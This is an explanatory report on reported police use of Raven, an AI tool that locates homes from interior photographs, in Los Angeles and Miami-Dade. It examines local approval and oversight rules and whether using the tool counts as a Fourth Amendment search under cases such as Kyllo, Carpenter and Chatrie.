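# Los Angeles and Miami-Dade police use of Raven and the civil-liberties response

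## What was disclosed about police use of Raven

Raven is an AI tool that estimates a home's location from photographs of its interior. In October 2026, the public learned that police in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade County, Florida, had acquired and used it. Privacy advocates and commentators, including the technology site TechRadar and the magazine The Nation, responded with questions about warrants, oversight and the privacy of the home.

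This outline is unconfirmed because it is based on a short news summary rather than a contract, a police record or the original reporting. Raven's maker and error rate are also not established, so nothing here depends on the tool working well.

| Item | Los Angeles | Miami-Dade |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and use | Reported, unconfirmed | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Who disclosed it, and from what documents | Not established | Not established |
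| Date, and whether by purchase, trial, grant or gift | Not established | Not established |
| Cost | Not established | Not established |
| Who may use it, and for which crimes | Not established | Not established |
| Any case in which officers used it | Not established | Not established |

Records may still exist for the rows marked "not established", and a purchase order or the October coverage itself may well settle several of them. The Los Angeles force is presumably the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), but this needs confirming. The missing date matters in Miami-Dade because the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, under an elected sheriff, replaced the Miami-Dade Police Department on January 7, 2025. Without a date, it is unclear which agency acquired Raven or whose approval it needed.

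### Why a home's location matters

A photograph of a bedroom or a kitchen can circulate with no address attached. A tool that supplied the address would let officers connect the photograph to a specific home and to everyone who lives there, including people who appear in no photograph. American law also protects homes more closely than most places. The Fourth Amendment, as reproduced in Justia's *Fourth Amendment of the U.S. Constitution*, protects "houses" against unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to describe the place officers will search. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), Justice Antonin Scalia called the home "first among equals" under the amendment.

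That case began in 2006, when a Miami-Dade detective received an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. The tip was a lead, meaning information that investigators can use to decide where to look next but that does not prove anything by itself. Fifteen minutes of watching the house added nothing. A second detective then took a drug-sniffing dog onto the front porch, and the dog signalled at the door. Police used that signal to obtain a warrant and found marijuana plants. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the sniff was itself a search, that the detectives had lacked probable cause for it, and that the warrant was therefore invalid. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the sniff was a search and affirmed.

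A Fourth Amendment search is a government act that intrudes on a protected place, as on Jardines's porch, or on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Officers looking for evidence of a crime ordinarily need a warrant from a neutral magistrate to conduct a search, with exceptions for emergencies, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a decision about phone location records. The magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in the place named.

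An address proposed by software could enter an investigation as a lead, much as the tip did. The LAPD's civilian overseers restricted face recognition to investigative leads, according to JURIST's *Los Angeles Police Commission authorizes oversight for use of facial recognition technology* (2021). Federal guidance in DHS, DOJ and OSTP's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) recommends that police never treat a face-recognition result as the sole basis for identification or probable cause. Neither document governs Raven, which is a different technology.

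The harm from acting on a wrong address does not depend on how police got the address. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes a 2017 raid near Atlanta in which FBI agents had warrants for a house where they believed gang members were hiding, but their GPS directed them to a different one. They forced their way in, set off a stun grenade, handcuffed one resident and pointed guns at the family. An agent realized the mistake after noticing the address on the family's mail.

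## Who must approve such a tool in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade

In Los Angeles, a civilian board must vote in public before the LAPD acquires or uses certain kinds of technology, and a tool that locates homes from photographs probably qualifies. In Miami-Dade, an elected sheriff chooses what to buy, and the county government influences those purchases mainly through the budget. It is unclear whether the Los Angeles board ever voted on Raven, and no evidence so far shows that either force broke a rule.

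### The approval procedure in Los Angeles

The board is the five-member Board of Police Commissioners, usually called the Police Commission. On August 16, 2022, it approved Special Order No. 11, which then-Chief Michel Moore issued the next day. LAPD's *Acquisition and Annual Reporting of Certain Information Systems and Technologies* (2022) contains the order's text, which became part of the department's manual. The order covers new technology that the department intends to use "in an enforcement or investigative capacity" and that affects rights under the federal or California constitution. The steps below date from 2022, and the department may have amended them since.

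1. The officer or unit that wants the tool fills in a request form. It asks what the tool does, where and in which investigations officers will use it, what data it collects, who may use the data and what it costs. One of the boxes for the type of technology is "Geolocation tracking". The requester also drafts a policy on who may use the tool, for what, how long the department keeps the data and who audits it, or else explains why existing policies already cover these points.
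2. The requester's commanding officer checks the form and forwards it to Innovation Management Division, the LAPD unit that reviews new technology.
3. That division vets the vendor, the product and the proposed use, and writes an evaluation for the chief.
4. If the division conditionally approves the request, the requester writes a second and longer document, the Technology Use and Data Privacy Report, in consultation with the division.
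5. The department's training staff prepare a plan for teaching officers to use the tool and explaining its limits.
6. The chief considers the whole package. If the chief agrees, it goes to the Police Commission.
7. LAPD staff present the proposal in open session, where the public can comment, and the commissioners vote.

Staff may not "acquire or use any technology subject to this policy" until the commission has approved the policy, the application and the training. Even a free trial needs a vote, because it involves use. The order also covers anything "owned, licensed, used, or shared by or with the Department", which would include a login that a detective borrowed from another agency.

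For a photo-location tool, the privacy report would probably be the most informative document in the package. It has to state whether a third party will receive any data, and an officer who uploads a picture of somebody's bedroom to a company's server is giving that company data. It also has to cover where the data will be stored, when the department will delete it, what alternatives exist and the technology's "track record".

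That last heading is the closest the paperwork comes to covering accuracy. The order does not require an error rate or a test by anyone other than the vendor, and accuracy is not on the list of topics that staff must present to the commission, though a commissioner could ask about it. This omission is serious because the tool outputs an address, and officers who trust a wrong one may end up at a stranger's door.

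After approval, the reviewing division must report to the commission each year on how often officers used each covered technology, how well it worked, whether they followed the policy and what it cost. This requirement also applies to technology that the department already had in August 2022. If Raven somehow predates the order, the lack of a prior vote would be unsurprising, but Raven should still appear in the annual reports.

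### Whether the Los Angeles rule covers a photo-location tool

All of this depends on whether the tool counts as "technology" under the LAPD order. A system counts if it either "can access non-public places or information" or "aggregates publicly available information which can reveal considerable personal information about individuals".

The first question is whether the tool gives officers access to non-public information. The inside of a home is a non-public place, and usually nobody has published the link between an anonymous photograph and a street address, so a tool that supplies the link gives officers non-public information they did not have before. The opposing argument is that officers already hold the photograph and the software only draws an inference from it. The software does not enter the home, switch on a camera or open a private account, so on this view whoever obtained the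 image did the accessing.

This objection would also exempt face recognition, since that software works on images that police already hold. But the commission plainly meant to include face recognition. According to the Los Angeles Times's *Police Commission Sets New Rules for LAPD's Use of Surveillance Tech* (2022), the rules introduced new measures for tracking the LAPD's use of a county face-recognition system. An interpretation of "access" that excludes such software is hard to reconcile with those measures.

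Whether Raven aggregates information depends on how it works, which is unclear. If it compares each photograph with a stored collection of pictures that anyone can find online, each tied to an address, then it plainly does. If the developers instead trained a model on such pictures and kept no collection, the department could argue that the finished product aggregates nothing, even though the developers had to aggregate many pictures to make it. If the pictures came from private sources, they would not be "publicly available", but the tool would then be drawing on non-public information, which strengthens the argument about access. It is hard to think of a design that avoids both the aggregation part and the access part.

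An address attached to a photograph of the home's interior identifies a household and shows how its members live. Those two facts are much more useful to an investigator together than either is alone, so the combination is "considerable" personal information even if a single address might not be.

The manual requires employees to file a request when a tool "may have an impact" on privacy rights or civil liberties, and a tool can meet that standard even if most individual uses of it are not Fourth Amendment searches. A department lawyer who wanted to avoid a vote could cite the order's narrower stated purpose, which is to govern technology that affects constitutional rights, and argue that no such right is at stake if running a photograph through the tool is not a search. Internal systems that collect nothing about the public, such as radios and email, are exempt, but an investigative tool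 is not an internal system in that sense. The commission can add exemptions in consultation with the chief, but it is unclear whether it has done so for anything like Raven.

So the better reading is that the order covers such a tool. A more practical weakness is that the employee who wants the product is the first to apply the definition. The reviewing division can mark a product as "Surveillance technology" on its part of the form, but it reviews only what employees submit. A detective who sincerely thinks of a photo-location website as a kind of search engine may never fill in the form. The order also has no express rule for new features that a vendor adds to software the department already uses.

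### The court-order exception

The LAPD does not need the commission's approval for technology "approved or prescribed by a court order", or for equipment it needs to carry out such an order. When the commission debated the rule, Lizabeth Rhodes, who directed the department's Office of Constitutional Policing and Policy, gave wiretaps and GPS trackers as examples.

Those examples are fairly easy, because a judge who authorizes a wiretap knows that police will tap a line. A photo-location tool is harder. A judge might issue a warrant to search a phone, and officers might then run the photographs they find on it through the tool. The judge has approved the search but may never have heard of the tool. If the court must approve the technology itself, the exception does not apply. If officers need only be carrying out a warrant when they use the tool, the exception is very broad, since detectives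 routinely work with warrants. The first reading fits the words better, because they refer to technology that a court approved, and a warrant for a phone approves a search rather than the tool.

Commissioner Dale Bonner worried about this at the time. The Los Angeles Times reported that he asked whether the exception was too broad and imagined the commission learning of a troubling tool only to hear that a court had ordered its use three years earlier. No other commissioner expressed hesitation, and the vote was unanimous. The exception also affects the annual reports, which must give the commission only aggregate figures and leave out investigative details of court-ordered use that could interfere with a continuing case.

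If a search finds no vote on Raven, the department might have skipped a required step, judged the tool to be outside the definition, relied on a court order, or had the tool before the rule existed. The request form and the privacy report, if they exist, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Why Los Angeles adopted the rule, and who opposed it

The commission had good reason to want advance notice. The Los Angeles Times had found that officers used face recognition about 32,000 times over several years while the department denied using it. In January 2021 the commission responded with rules for the technology, including one limiting its use to investigative leads. Under the policy in force by August 2022, trained officers could use only one platform, run by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which compared a suspect's image only with mugshots.

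An internal LAPD investigation had meanwhile found that a handful of detectives used Clearview AI, a commercial face-recognition product. Clearview claimed to have a database of three billion photographs scraped from the internet. Clearview is a closer precedent for Raven than a mugshot database is, because a commercial product that draws on the open internet can reach people with no connection to a crime, not just those police have already arrested.

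The two episodes involve different failures. A public vote is a good remedy when an institution uses a tool for years and denies it, because the vote creates a record that contradicts the denial. It is a weaker remedy when a few detectives have access to a commercial website, because it depends on them asking before they use it, and the order includes no penalty for those who don't.

Advocates who opposed the new rule in 2022 wanted the technology rejected more than they wanted a stricter rule. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said that earlier policies of this kind had made abusive practices look legitimate without restraining them. "It sets the tone and gives them a free license," Khan said. Khan cited predictive policing programs, since dismantled, that had disproportionately targeted Black and Latino communities, and the department's failure to disclose its use of face recognition.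 Khan also criticized the commission for doing too little to consult the neighborhoods that would be surveilled most.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) at first supported civilian boards to oversee police technology, but by 2022 it had joined Khan's coalition and the local Black Lives Matter chapter in opposing one for Los Angeles. Mohammad Tajsar, a senior staff attorney at the ACLU of Southern California, thought these technologies were so invasive, and the LAPD so unfit to have them, that no rules could meaningfully limit the danger.

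Eileen Decker, a commissioner, replied that the policy would ensure continued oversight. Moore, the chief, called the safeguards among the strongest in the country and said they were valuable "in building public trust". Neither reply really answers Tajsar's claim that rules do not work on technology like this. The rules in Los Angeles could be better than those elsewhere and still not work.

The commission's own records could test Khan's prediction, but not Tajsar's. If the rule only gives cover for decisions the department has already made, the commission would probably approve nearly everything and change little. Counting the proposals it has rejected, narrowed or sent back since 2022 would help settle the matter, although the count would miss any tools the department didn't propose because it expected a refusal. Whether or not Khan is right, the ban on acquiring a tool before the vote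 gives critics a date, a document and a chance to object before officers come to depend on the product.

### The sheriff's independence in Miami-Dade

In November 2018, Florida voters approved Amendment 10, which requires every county to elect a sheriff. Until it took effect in Miami-Dade in January 2025, the police were a county department, and the county mayor held the sheriff's powers.

The change moved the decision about new tools out of the county government. In their agreement, the county and the new office describe themselves as "independent entities, and not agents for one another" (Miami-Dade County, 2025). Staff who transferred to the office work under the sheriff's sole direction. Chapter 30 of the Florida Statutes also specifically protects sheriffs' independence in "the purchase and procurement of supplies and equipment" (Florida Senate, *Sheriffs*, 2026). This presumably includes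 software, though it is not named.

Rosie Cordero-Stutz, the current sheriff, therefore does not have to persuade the county commission before deciding that deputies should use a photo-location tool. Chapter 30 has sections on budgets, fees, badges and the color of patrol cars, but none on surveillance technology. The sheriff answers directly to voters, but they can hold the sheriff accountable only for things they know about, and an election gives them little opportunity to express a view on one piece of software.

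Before 2025, at least some police tools went before the Miami-Dade county commission. Bonzon-Keenan's *Resolution approving the Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) records that in February 2021 the county attorney's office put an agreement on the commission's agenda that would give the police department access to a state facial analysis system for six years. That agreement was with the state agency responsible for highway safety and motor vehicles, so a software subscription would not necessarily have come before the commissioners as well. Still, if the police department acquired Raven before the sheriff took over, it did so as part of the county government, under county purchasing rules. The January 2025 agreement provided for the department's contracts and software licenses to pass to the sheriff, so the sheriff may have inherited Raven without choosing it.

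### What the county can do through money and purchasing

The Miami-Dade sheriff must send the county commission a proposed budget by May 1 each year. The Florida Senate text requires the sheriff to divide spending among law enforcement, corrections and court services, and then into broad types such as personnel, operating expenses and capital outlay. Commissioners may raise or cut these items at public hearings, but they may not change anything at the "subobject code level", the finest level of the accounts, or demand confidential details of investigations. A sheriff who objects to a cut has 30 days to appeal to the state Administration Commission, whose decision is final.

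The most important provision for a tool like Raven, at the end of the same section, lets the sheriff move money between categories and between code levels after the commissioners have approved the budget. If the commissioners disliked the tool and cut the operating budget by its price, the sheriff could still buy it with money from elsewhere in the budget.

Florida counties used to have more control over sheriffs' budgets. In January 2022 the Florida Supreme Court unanimously held that a sheriff had to go through the county's budget amendment process to move money between objects, the broad types of spending, according to Alachua County (2022), which won the case. The present statute allows sheriffs to make those transfers themselves, on the grounds that they are independent.

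County officials still influence the sheriff's total budget. In 2025, Cordero-Stutz asked for almost $94 million more and settled for an additional $31.8 million, according to *Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz says budget funding agreement reached with county officials* (2025), a report from the South Florida public radio station WLRN. The whole budget was about $1.1 billion. A sheriff who needs the county's goodwill for tens of millions of dollars may well listen to commissioners who dislike a particular tool, but this political influence gives them no right of approval.

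The published budgets also show little about what the sheriff has bought. Miami-Dade County's *FY 2025-26 Adopted Budget and Multi-Year Capital Plan* has a $663,000 program for technology to investigate "homicides and other crimes" and another, of almost $3.9 million, for technology and equipment across the office. Neither entry names a product. The county's *FY 2024-25 Adopted Budget and Multi-Year Capital Plan* is more specific in at least one case, listing a program for social media analytics software. A search of these documents for Raven could find nothing even if the office had paid for it. State law also lets a sheriff draw a check for investigative expenses and disclose on the voucher only what the sheriff considers proper, though it is unclear whether a software fee would count as such an expense.

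Under Florida Statutes' *Office of the sheriff*, which governs the transition, the sheriff must also use the county's purchasing services until at least September 30, 2028, and follow county procedures for purchases that require competition. This applies "notwithstanding any provision to the contrary", so it seems to take priority over sheriffs' general independence in buying equipment. A large contract for a photo-location tool would therefore go through county staff.

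It is uncertain how large a contract the mayor could award without further approval. Miami-Dade County's *Master Procurement Implementing Order* (2025) sets out who may award contracts, and a county resolution mentions an ordinance that raised the value of those the mayor may award under delegated authority. The sheriff and the county left the details of how procurement services would work to later agreements. Even a full competitive process mostly checks fairness and price. It does not require anyone to consider how the product affects the privacy of people at home, and a free trial or a gift might avoid the process altogether.

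The county has a policy on AI. In July 2023 the commissioners told the mayor to draw up guiding principles for AI in "County Departments", and she reported back in April 2025 in *Second Report on Miami-Dade County's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine Cava, 2025). By then the sheriff's office had been independent for three months, and it is unclear whether the principles bind it. No county rule has come to light that requires approval of surveillance technology as Special Order No. 11 does, though one may exist in the county code or in the agreements on services. A resident could confirm this with the county attorney.

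County commissioners can act on police surveillance even without the power to approve it. In September 2026, the commission in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted 7–0 to demand answers from its sheriff about how long the office kept data from license-plate cameras, according to WLRN's *Palm Beach County hits the brakes on Flock cameras over privacy fears* (2026). It also paused all new permits for cameras along county roads. The sheriff's office operated 83 license-plate readers at the time. Miami-Dade commissioners could ask similar questions about Raven. The pause on permits would be harder to copy, because a program that analyzes photographs doesn't need a pole on anyone's land.

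### Florida's limits on civilian oversight

Florida's House Bill 601, which took effect on July 1, 2024, restricts civilian review boards, where residents who distrust a police tool might seek help. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to law enforcement and correctional officers* (2024) bars local governments from adopting or enforcing ordinances on how agencies receive, process or investigate misconduct complaints against officers, except as the statute itself provides. It also bars ordinances on civilian oversight of those investigations.

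The law allows a sheriff to set up a board of three to seven members to review the office's policies and procedures. The sheriff picks all the members, one of whom must be a retired law enforcement officer.

HB 601 does not address technology purchases. A county ordinance requiring a public hearing before the sheriff acquired surveillance software would not obviously fall under the ban, because it would not concern misconduct complaints. It would more likely conflict with the older law on sheriffs' independence in purchasing. HB 601 becomes relevant once officers have used a tool. If deputies went to the wrong home because of a suggested address and the resident accused them of misconduct, the county could not use an ordinance to give civilians oversight of the investigation.

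WLRN's *Civilian police oversight in Florida crumbles after new law kicks in* reports that at least 20 city and county oversight boards were active before the law took effect, and that at least 15 dissolved or stopped work afterwards. Miami-Dade County's Independent Civilian Panel was among those that dissolved. The City of Miami's separate panel, the best known in the state, lost its funding in August 2024 and closed in September.

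The bill's supporters wanted misconduct investigations to follow the same procedure everywhere, and they worried that review boards discouraged people from applying for police jobs. Wyman Duggan, the Republican state representative behind the bill, objected that board members might lack relevant expertise and fixed standards, and could subject an officer to "an endless process of public scrutiny". Steve Zona, a former president of the state's Fraternal Order of Police, a police union, called the panels partisan. He thought even boards chosen by police chiefs and sheriffs were useless and existed to "appease the community". The Florida Senate passed the bill unanimously, and 28 members of the House voted against it.

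The ACLU of Florida thought that most of the boards need not have closed. Simon, Shaw and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Effect of House Bill 601 on the Activities of Existing Citizen-Review Panels*, a memo to review panels and local government attorneys, that the ban applies to ordinances, so it does not affect panels created by a city charter or a mayor's executive order. They also argued that it changed little even for the other panels. An older statute already prevented outsiders from investigating officers, so the panels had only read the files of closed cases and commented on them. The memo's argument was that overseeing an investigation means supervising it while it is under way, so reviewing a closed case does not count as oversight.

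Tampa's city attorney, Andrea Zelman, disagreed and told the city council that reviewing closed investigations was a form of oversight. Zelman recommended dissolving the city's board and said, "We really have no choice." Zelman may have the stronger position on this point. People commonly use "oversight" for a review after the event, and if Simon and colleagues are right, the legislature banned things that were already illegal. A court might hesitate to conclude that, particularly when the bill's sponsor said the aim was to eliminate the existing boards. The argument about charters has had some practical support, since Key West's board, which is based on the city charter, was still operating after the law took effect.

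The ACLU's memo is more persuasive on policy review, the panel function that matters most for a tool like Raven. Several panels reviewed police policies and made recommendations independently of any complaint. The text of the ban mentions only complaints and the investigations that follow them. A county could apparently still ask a group of residents to study the sheriff's policy on photo-location software and publish its opinion, which the sheriff would be free to ignore.

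In June 2024, while the mayor still held the sheriff's powers, the Miami-Dade county commission directed the mayor to create a three-member civilian oversight board under the new law, according to Bonzon-Keenan's *Resolution directing the County Mayor to establish a three member civilian oversight* (2024). The resolution allowed the board to review policies and procedures but only to advise, and required it to follow the state's open-meetings law. It set the board to expire on September 30, 2024, more than three months before the sheriff took office.

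The significance of the earlier panel's loss is easy to overstate. A Miami Herald commentary that regretted the loss conceded that civilian panels without subpoena power are usually limited and that Miami-Dade's took over a year to get going. Still, the panel gave people somewhere to go if they felt the department had ignored a complaint, and it did not depend on the sheriff being willing to create it.

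It is unclear whether Cordero-Stutz has appointed a board under the 2024 law. Such a board might resemble the Tampa police chief's advisory panel. Carlos Valdes, a panel member who chaired Tampa's old city board, told reporters that the new panel meets quarterly instead of monthly, keeps no recordings and evaluates department policies instead of closed cases. He had feared a "dog and pony show" but felt more optimistic after the first meeting. A similar panel in Miami-Dade could examine the rules for using Raven if the sheriff wanted it to, but the statute gives such a board no power to stop a purchase.

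## Whether running a photo through the tool is a search

Officers may need a warrant to use Raven on a particular photograph even if the Police Commission approves the tool or the sheriff buys it lawfully. Under the Fourth Amendment, police often need a warrant to obtain a photograph, depending on where it comes from. Analyzing a photograph they already hold lawfully is probably not a search under current law, although two Supreme Court decisions support a serious argument that it is. Neither decision involved a tool that locates homes from pictures, so how they apply to Raven is unsettled.

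The distinction matters most to people who did not take the picture. A defendant cannot exclude evidence by relying on someone else's rights, as Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie* case. If officers unlawfully search a guest's phone and find a photograph of the host's kitchen, the guest can object to that search, but the host probably can't. Any constitutional objection the host has to how police found the house would have to be to the analysis of the photograph.

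### Where the photograph comes from

Police ordinarily do not need a warrant to look at a photograph that anyone can see, such as one in a property listing or on a public social media account. The Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", even at home, a principle that Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens repeated in his dissent in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). "Knowingly" leaves some room for argument, because a landlord or former partner may have posted the picture without telling the residents.

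Police can also accept a photograph from a victim or witness. If a suspect sent that person the picture, any objection is ordinarily defeated by the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily give to others. The doctrine comes from two cases that the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in *Chatrie*. In 1976 the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank, and in 1979 it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dialed. The bank customer had taken the risk that the bank would pass the information on, and someone who sends a photograph to an acquaintance takes a similar risk.

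The question is more complicated when the picture comes from a technology company's tip. In *United States v. Maher*, a 2024 federal appeals case, Google's software had flagged a file by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from an image. Although a Google worker had once looked at another copy of the image, the court held that officers went beyond Google's own search when they opened the file, because they "learned more than the hash value". Officers who receive a flagged picture may therefore need a warrant to view it, let alone to use the tool to find the room it shows.

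Police ordinarily need a warrant or the owner's consent to get a photograph from a seized phone. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that, because phones hold so much personal information, officers could not search an arrested person's phone without a warrant, although they could search a handbag. Consent can be easy to get. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which, according to police, the suspect gave officers the passcode and agreed to a search.

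A judge must also tailor a phone warrant to the reasons for the search. A warrant to look for messages about drug sales might not allow officers to work out where every bedroom photo on the phone was taken. A court could decide that using Raven this way went beyond the warrant without deciding whether the analysis is itself a search. Officers could avoid the problem by describing the tool in their warrant application.

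When police demand a photograph from a company, the federal Stored Communications Act applies. It requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data, according to the Congressional Research Service. After *Chatrie*, a warrant is the safe course for photographs in a private account. The U.S. Supreme Court listed photographs, along with emails and calendars, among the things a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The case did not concern photographs, but the majority used them as an example of what the Fourth Amendment already protects.

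### Devices that reveal the inside of a home

The argument that analysis is itself a search starts with *Kyllo*. Agent William Elliott suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing it indoors usually requires powerful lamps, so in January 1992 Elliott and Dan Haas pointed a thermal imager at the home from a vehicle across the street. The scan showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

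The justices ruled 5–4 that the scan was a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to obtain "any information regarding the interior of the home" that they could not have obtained without physically entering. The rule applies at least when the technology is not in general public use. The information does not have to be sensitive, because in a home "all details are intimate details".

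This could apply to Raven. If the suggested address is right, officers who had only a picture of an unknown room now know what is inside a particular house. Without a public picture of the same room or a witness who recognized it, they might have had to enter the house to learn that. The address is rarely secret, but here, as under the LAPD's order, the combination of address and picture matters more than either alone.

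The larger difficulty is that the imager in *Kyllo* measured heat coming from the house, whereas Raven works from a picture that someone else took. Stevens thought that even the agents in that case had only drawn conclusions from the heat of the outside walls, and that calling their thought processes a search would be "quite absurd". He imagined an officer who watches a man carry a pizza into a house and concludes that someone inside likes pizza. Scalia replied that the measurement was the search, but he agreed in a footnote that an inference alone is not one. All nine justices therefore accepted the principle that police would rely on if someone challenged their use of Raven.

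That agreement may be less decisive for a tool like Raven. The officer in Stevens's example needs only common knowledge about pizza, while Raven compares a room with a vast number of others, which no detective could do by thinking. The justices had no reason in 2001 to consider whether such a comparison was a mere inference. Still, a court would have to extend *Kyllo* to cover Raven, because the agents in that case gathered new information from the home and officers using Raven do not.

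The condition about general public use could also defeat the argument. Stevens noted that the manufacturer had made nearly a thousand of the imagers, that there were 5,000 to 6,000 units of a competing product, and that anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. The majority was still confident that thermal imaging was not "routine", but it did not say how common a device must become before police can use it without a warrant. Stevens called the condition "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment spreads.

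It is unclear whether Raven's maker sells it only to police. If the public can use software that does the same thing, the government would have a good argument that *Kyllo* no longer applies. The argument would not be conclusive, because the words "at least" in the *Kyllo* opinion left open whether using a common device could also be a search.

### Phone location records

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) supports the argument in a different way. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained records of the cell sites that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that accessing seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that phone location records reveal far more than bank records do, and that people don't really "share" them with a phone company, because they can hardly avoid creating them. The records also let police cheaply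 reconstruct anyone's past movements, even if nobody suspected that person at the time. The Court did not decide whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

They answered that question in *Chatrie*. In May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage indicated he had been talking on a phone. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to provide data about phones within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The data came from Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters.

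Google first provided an hour of data on 19 unnamed users. Officers chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. It then named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, which four other justices joined in full, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons.

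The government argued that two hours of data was too little to reveal much about a person. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic could be private. She also rejected the idea that police can take a small amount of protected information without conducting a search. An officer who barely opens a front door and sees only the hallway rug has still conducted a search, as the justices explained in *Kyllo*.

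The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, since Chatrie had turned on Location History and about two-thirds of Google account holders had not. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law blog, concluded that the decision "casts serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information.

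After *Chatrie*, police could not safely defend Raven by arguing that one address is too little information to matter, or that people lose their privacy in photographs by backing them up to a company's server. But the search in that case took place when officers acquired protected records. If officers already hold a photograph lawfully, running it through Raven takes nothing more from the person's phone or account.

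Perhaps the closest comparison is with Google's last step, when it gave police the names behind anonymous data. Raven similarly attaches an address to an anonymous room. The justices sent the question of whether the warrant properly authorized each step back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers could choose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. If the appeals court agrees, critics of Raven could argue that identifying someone requires its own justification. The comparison is imperfect, because the geofence process began with a search of protected records.

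Jackson also noted that officers first sought further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. When police run a photograph through their own software, there may be no outside company to insist on limits.

### The opinions by Gorsuch and Alito

Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* would replace the expectation-of-privacy test with a property-based test of whether police searched a person's own "papers" or "effects". Gorsuch thought the location data belonged to Chatrie, who could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after leaving the keys with a valet.

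Under this approach, it would matter whose photograph police ran through Raven. A resident could argue that officers who took a picture from a private account and analyzed it were looking through the resident's effects to find something. The argument would not help someone whose home appears in a real estate agent's picture. Gorsuch also noted that a private company's search counts as a government search when officials enlist the company. A vendor that looked through customers' private photographs for the police could therefore create a constitutional problem even if no officer saw them.

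Alito, in dissent, thought the justices should not have decided the case. Police had relied on a warrant, so he expected the courts to admit the evidence under the good-faith exception whatever the justices said about the search. Google had also moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and could no longer respond to such warrants. On the merits, he thought the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the information. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed on that point, although she accepted *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part about whether to decide the case.

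Alito also distinguished files from the facts in them, arguing that even if Chatrie owned the location files, he did not own the fact that he had been near the credit union. A lawyer defending Raven could say the same about the fact that a kitchen is at a particular address. Alito's argument did not persuade the majority when police obtained the facts from protected records, but it may be more persuasive when police infer the facts from a picture they lawfully hold.

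Alito predicted that the majority's reasoning would extend beyond location data. He asked whether police would soon need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. If he is right, the argument against warrantless use of Raven will become stronger.

### Why the analysis may not be a search

Detectives have always studied photographs for clues about their location. If an officer may recognize a landmark through a window without a warrant, it is hard to see why using software that recognizes the window would require one. This is the best argument for the police, and *Riley* and *Maher* only partly answer it. They show that police may lawfully hold a phone or a file and still need a warrant to look inside. But they concern information that officers have not yet seen, while officers who have lawfully looked at a photograph have already seen the room it shows.

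A second argument is that whoever shared the photograph gave up any privacy in it. That argument is strong for a public post but, after *Chatrie*, weak for a picture in a private cloud account. Someone who removes the house number from a picture of a room before posting it falls in between, because they have shared the room but tried to keep the address private. A court would have to decide whether society recognizes their expectation of privacy in the address as reasonable. It might well find that society does not, because a viewer who knew the house could identify it immediately.

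The police could also argue that a single address is very different from the record of movements in *Carpenter*. This is true, so *Carpenter* alone probably does not make using Raven a search. But the argument does not answer *Kyllo*, where the Court found a search even though the agents learned only that parts of a house were warm.

Even if analysis is a search, the exception for emergencies would still apply. Officers would have a strong case for using the tool at once on a photograph that showed a child in immediate danger, but a much weaker one for using it on an old photograph in a property crime case.

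### What counts as searching a database

If Raven compares an uploaded picture with a large collection of others, that also raises the question of whose information police are searching. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, considers what happens when the government filters a huge database and receives a short list of results. He argues that the extent of any search should depend on "what information is exposed to human observation", including what the results reveal by implication, rather than on how much data passed through the filter.

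Suppose a detective uploads a photograph of a living room and the tool suggests three addresses. If the tool compared the photograph only with public property listings, the detective would learn which public pictures resemble the photograph. Under Kerr's test, there would probably be little or no search of the database, even if the software had processed pictures of a million homes. If the database contained private pictures, the results would reveal something about the private files of three households. That would probably be a small search, which would ordinarily require a warrant.

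The test is less clear about the uploaded photograph. Even if the database is entirely public, the results imply that a particular home contains the room in the picture. Kerr counts information that is "expressly or implicitly exposed", so a critic could argue that this connection counts too. The police would reply that exposing a fact is a search only if the fact was already protected, which raises again the disagreement over inferences in *Kyllo*.

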